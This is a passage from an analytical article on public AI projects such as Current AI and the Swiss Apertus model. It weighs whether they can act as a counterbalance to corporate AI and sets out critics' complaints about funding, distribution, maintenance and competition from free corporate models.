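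### Would companies behave differently?

Sanders and Schneier see public AI as a "necessary counterbalance" to corporate AI. To act as one, the public service must put new pressure on companies.

Big AI companies already face strong pressure to lower prices. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at 20% less than GPT-6 Astra, while competing with Anthropic, Google and a growing number of free Chinese models. A prototype chatbot from Geneva is unlikely to have added to that pressure.

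A public rival could have more influence on how companies handle consent for training data. Companies compete less on this because few customers can check where the data came from. The Swiss team, for example, removed web pages whose owners had objected after the archive copied them. When Sanders and Schneier wrote about Apertus in February 2026, almost six months after its release, they knew of no other developer that did this. If a large company now did the same, it would be the best evidence yet that a public model can act as a counterbalance, although European law is also moving companies toward this practice and could be the reason for the change.

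Public AI might also work through governments, even if it wins few customers. If a company told a regulator that it couldn't honour late objections, it would have to explain why a group of Swiss universities managed to do so with Apertus. For that, Apertus would need to be credible.

### The argument about scale

Critics have four main complaints, the most obvious of which is the small budget. According to the article for Spanish web developers, the first $3.2 million in grants is less than Meta spends on inference in a weekend. The article gives no source, but the comparison is plausible. Current AI has so far been small even among grant-makers. On 1 October, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, announced its second $50 million round of grants, for 163 American community organisations (*Supporting Communities*, 2026). The average grant was about $307,000, well below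 Current AI's $800,000, and none of the money went to groups outside the United States, such as Masakhane.

Distribution may be a greater weakness for Current AI than money. Google can offer people an AI model through a search page they already use, while Current AI has to persuade them to visit something new. The Public AI Inference Utility attracted more than 15,000 users in its first week, according to Public AI. That is respectable for a volunteer project, but far below the hundreds of millions who use the companies' chatbots. Apertus has been downloaded four million times, but this doesn't show how many people use it, and the project's community lead knows of about 70 outside deployments.

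Bdeir understands this problem from her own business. Her company littleBits sold electronic toys as fun, with education as a by-product, because parents wouldn't buy a box that promised to make their children smarter. "You have to sell the medicine with the sugar," she told Graham's interviewer. Alpha Chat has plenty of features that are good for users, such as its open model and delete button, but it isn't obvious what would make an ordinary ChatGPT user switch.

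The third complaint is about upkeep. Ten organisations can build a chatbot in seven weeks, but someone then has to keep repairing it. Schlag told Sanders and Schneier that maintaining a model for civic use involves many tasks that don't help academics publish or get tenure. Liip's tests show how fiddly this work can be. When its service gave the wrong population for Zurich, the error came only partly from Apertus, because the search software had fetched an out-of-date source. Such faults could take longer to find than to fix in a product with ten suppliers.

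Finally, companies already give models away. The Next Web doubted that a nonprofit could out-build them, which is fair if Current AI intends to train its own models. An organisation that assembles other people's components can use the free models as well as compete with them, but it risks a company ceasing to release new ones at any time.

The Spanish article also criticizes the lack of any figure for what 10,000 conversations a month would cost an online shop. At 5,000 tokens each, they would cost about $25 a month with the cheap model or $200 with GPT-6.2 Sol. For a customer of that size, the price of tokens is minor, and the main difficulties are support and legal responsibility. A nonprofit could provide both, but it would have to hire people to do so.

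Bdeir answers the complaint about money by calling scale "the Big Tech paradigm". She imagines an Indigenous elder in the Amazon who uses a tool made in Kenya to pass on knowledge of the forest in his own language. Her reply is right for neglected people. A tool can't be judged by its number of users when a language has only a few thousand speakers, and serving them costs little. It should be judged by whether the elder's grandchildren can understand the result and whether the tool still works in three years.

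A small public project can't substitute for Big Tech's AI, because a model's ability depends heavily on how much money and computing power its developers have. It can serve only partly as a fallback, since the model can be small but the service must have the capacity to take on a supplier's customers in a crisis. It can also set an example that regulators use to change the companies' behaviour, but it can't threaten to take away many of their customers.

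Bdeir also makes larger claims that her reply doesn't defend. She told Graham's interviewer that there is only "a short period" to stop a handful of companies from deciding how everyone experiences AI. Reaching a few communities well wouldn't stop them, and Current AI is trying to raise $2.5 billion because it wants to do more than reach a few communities.
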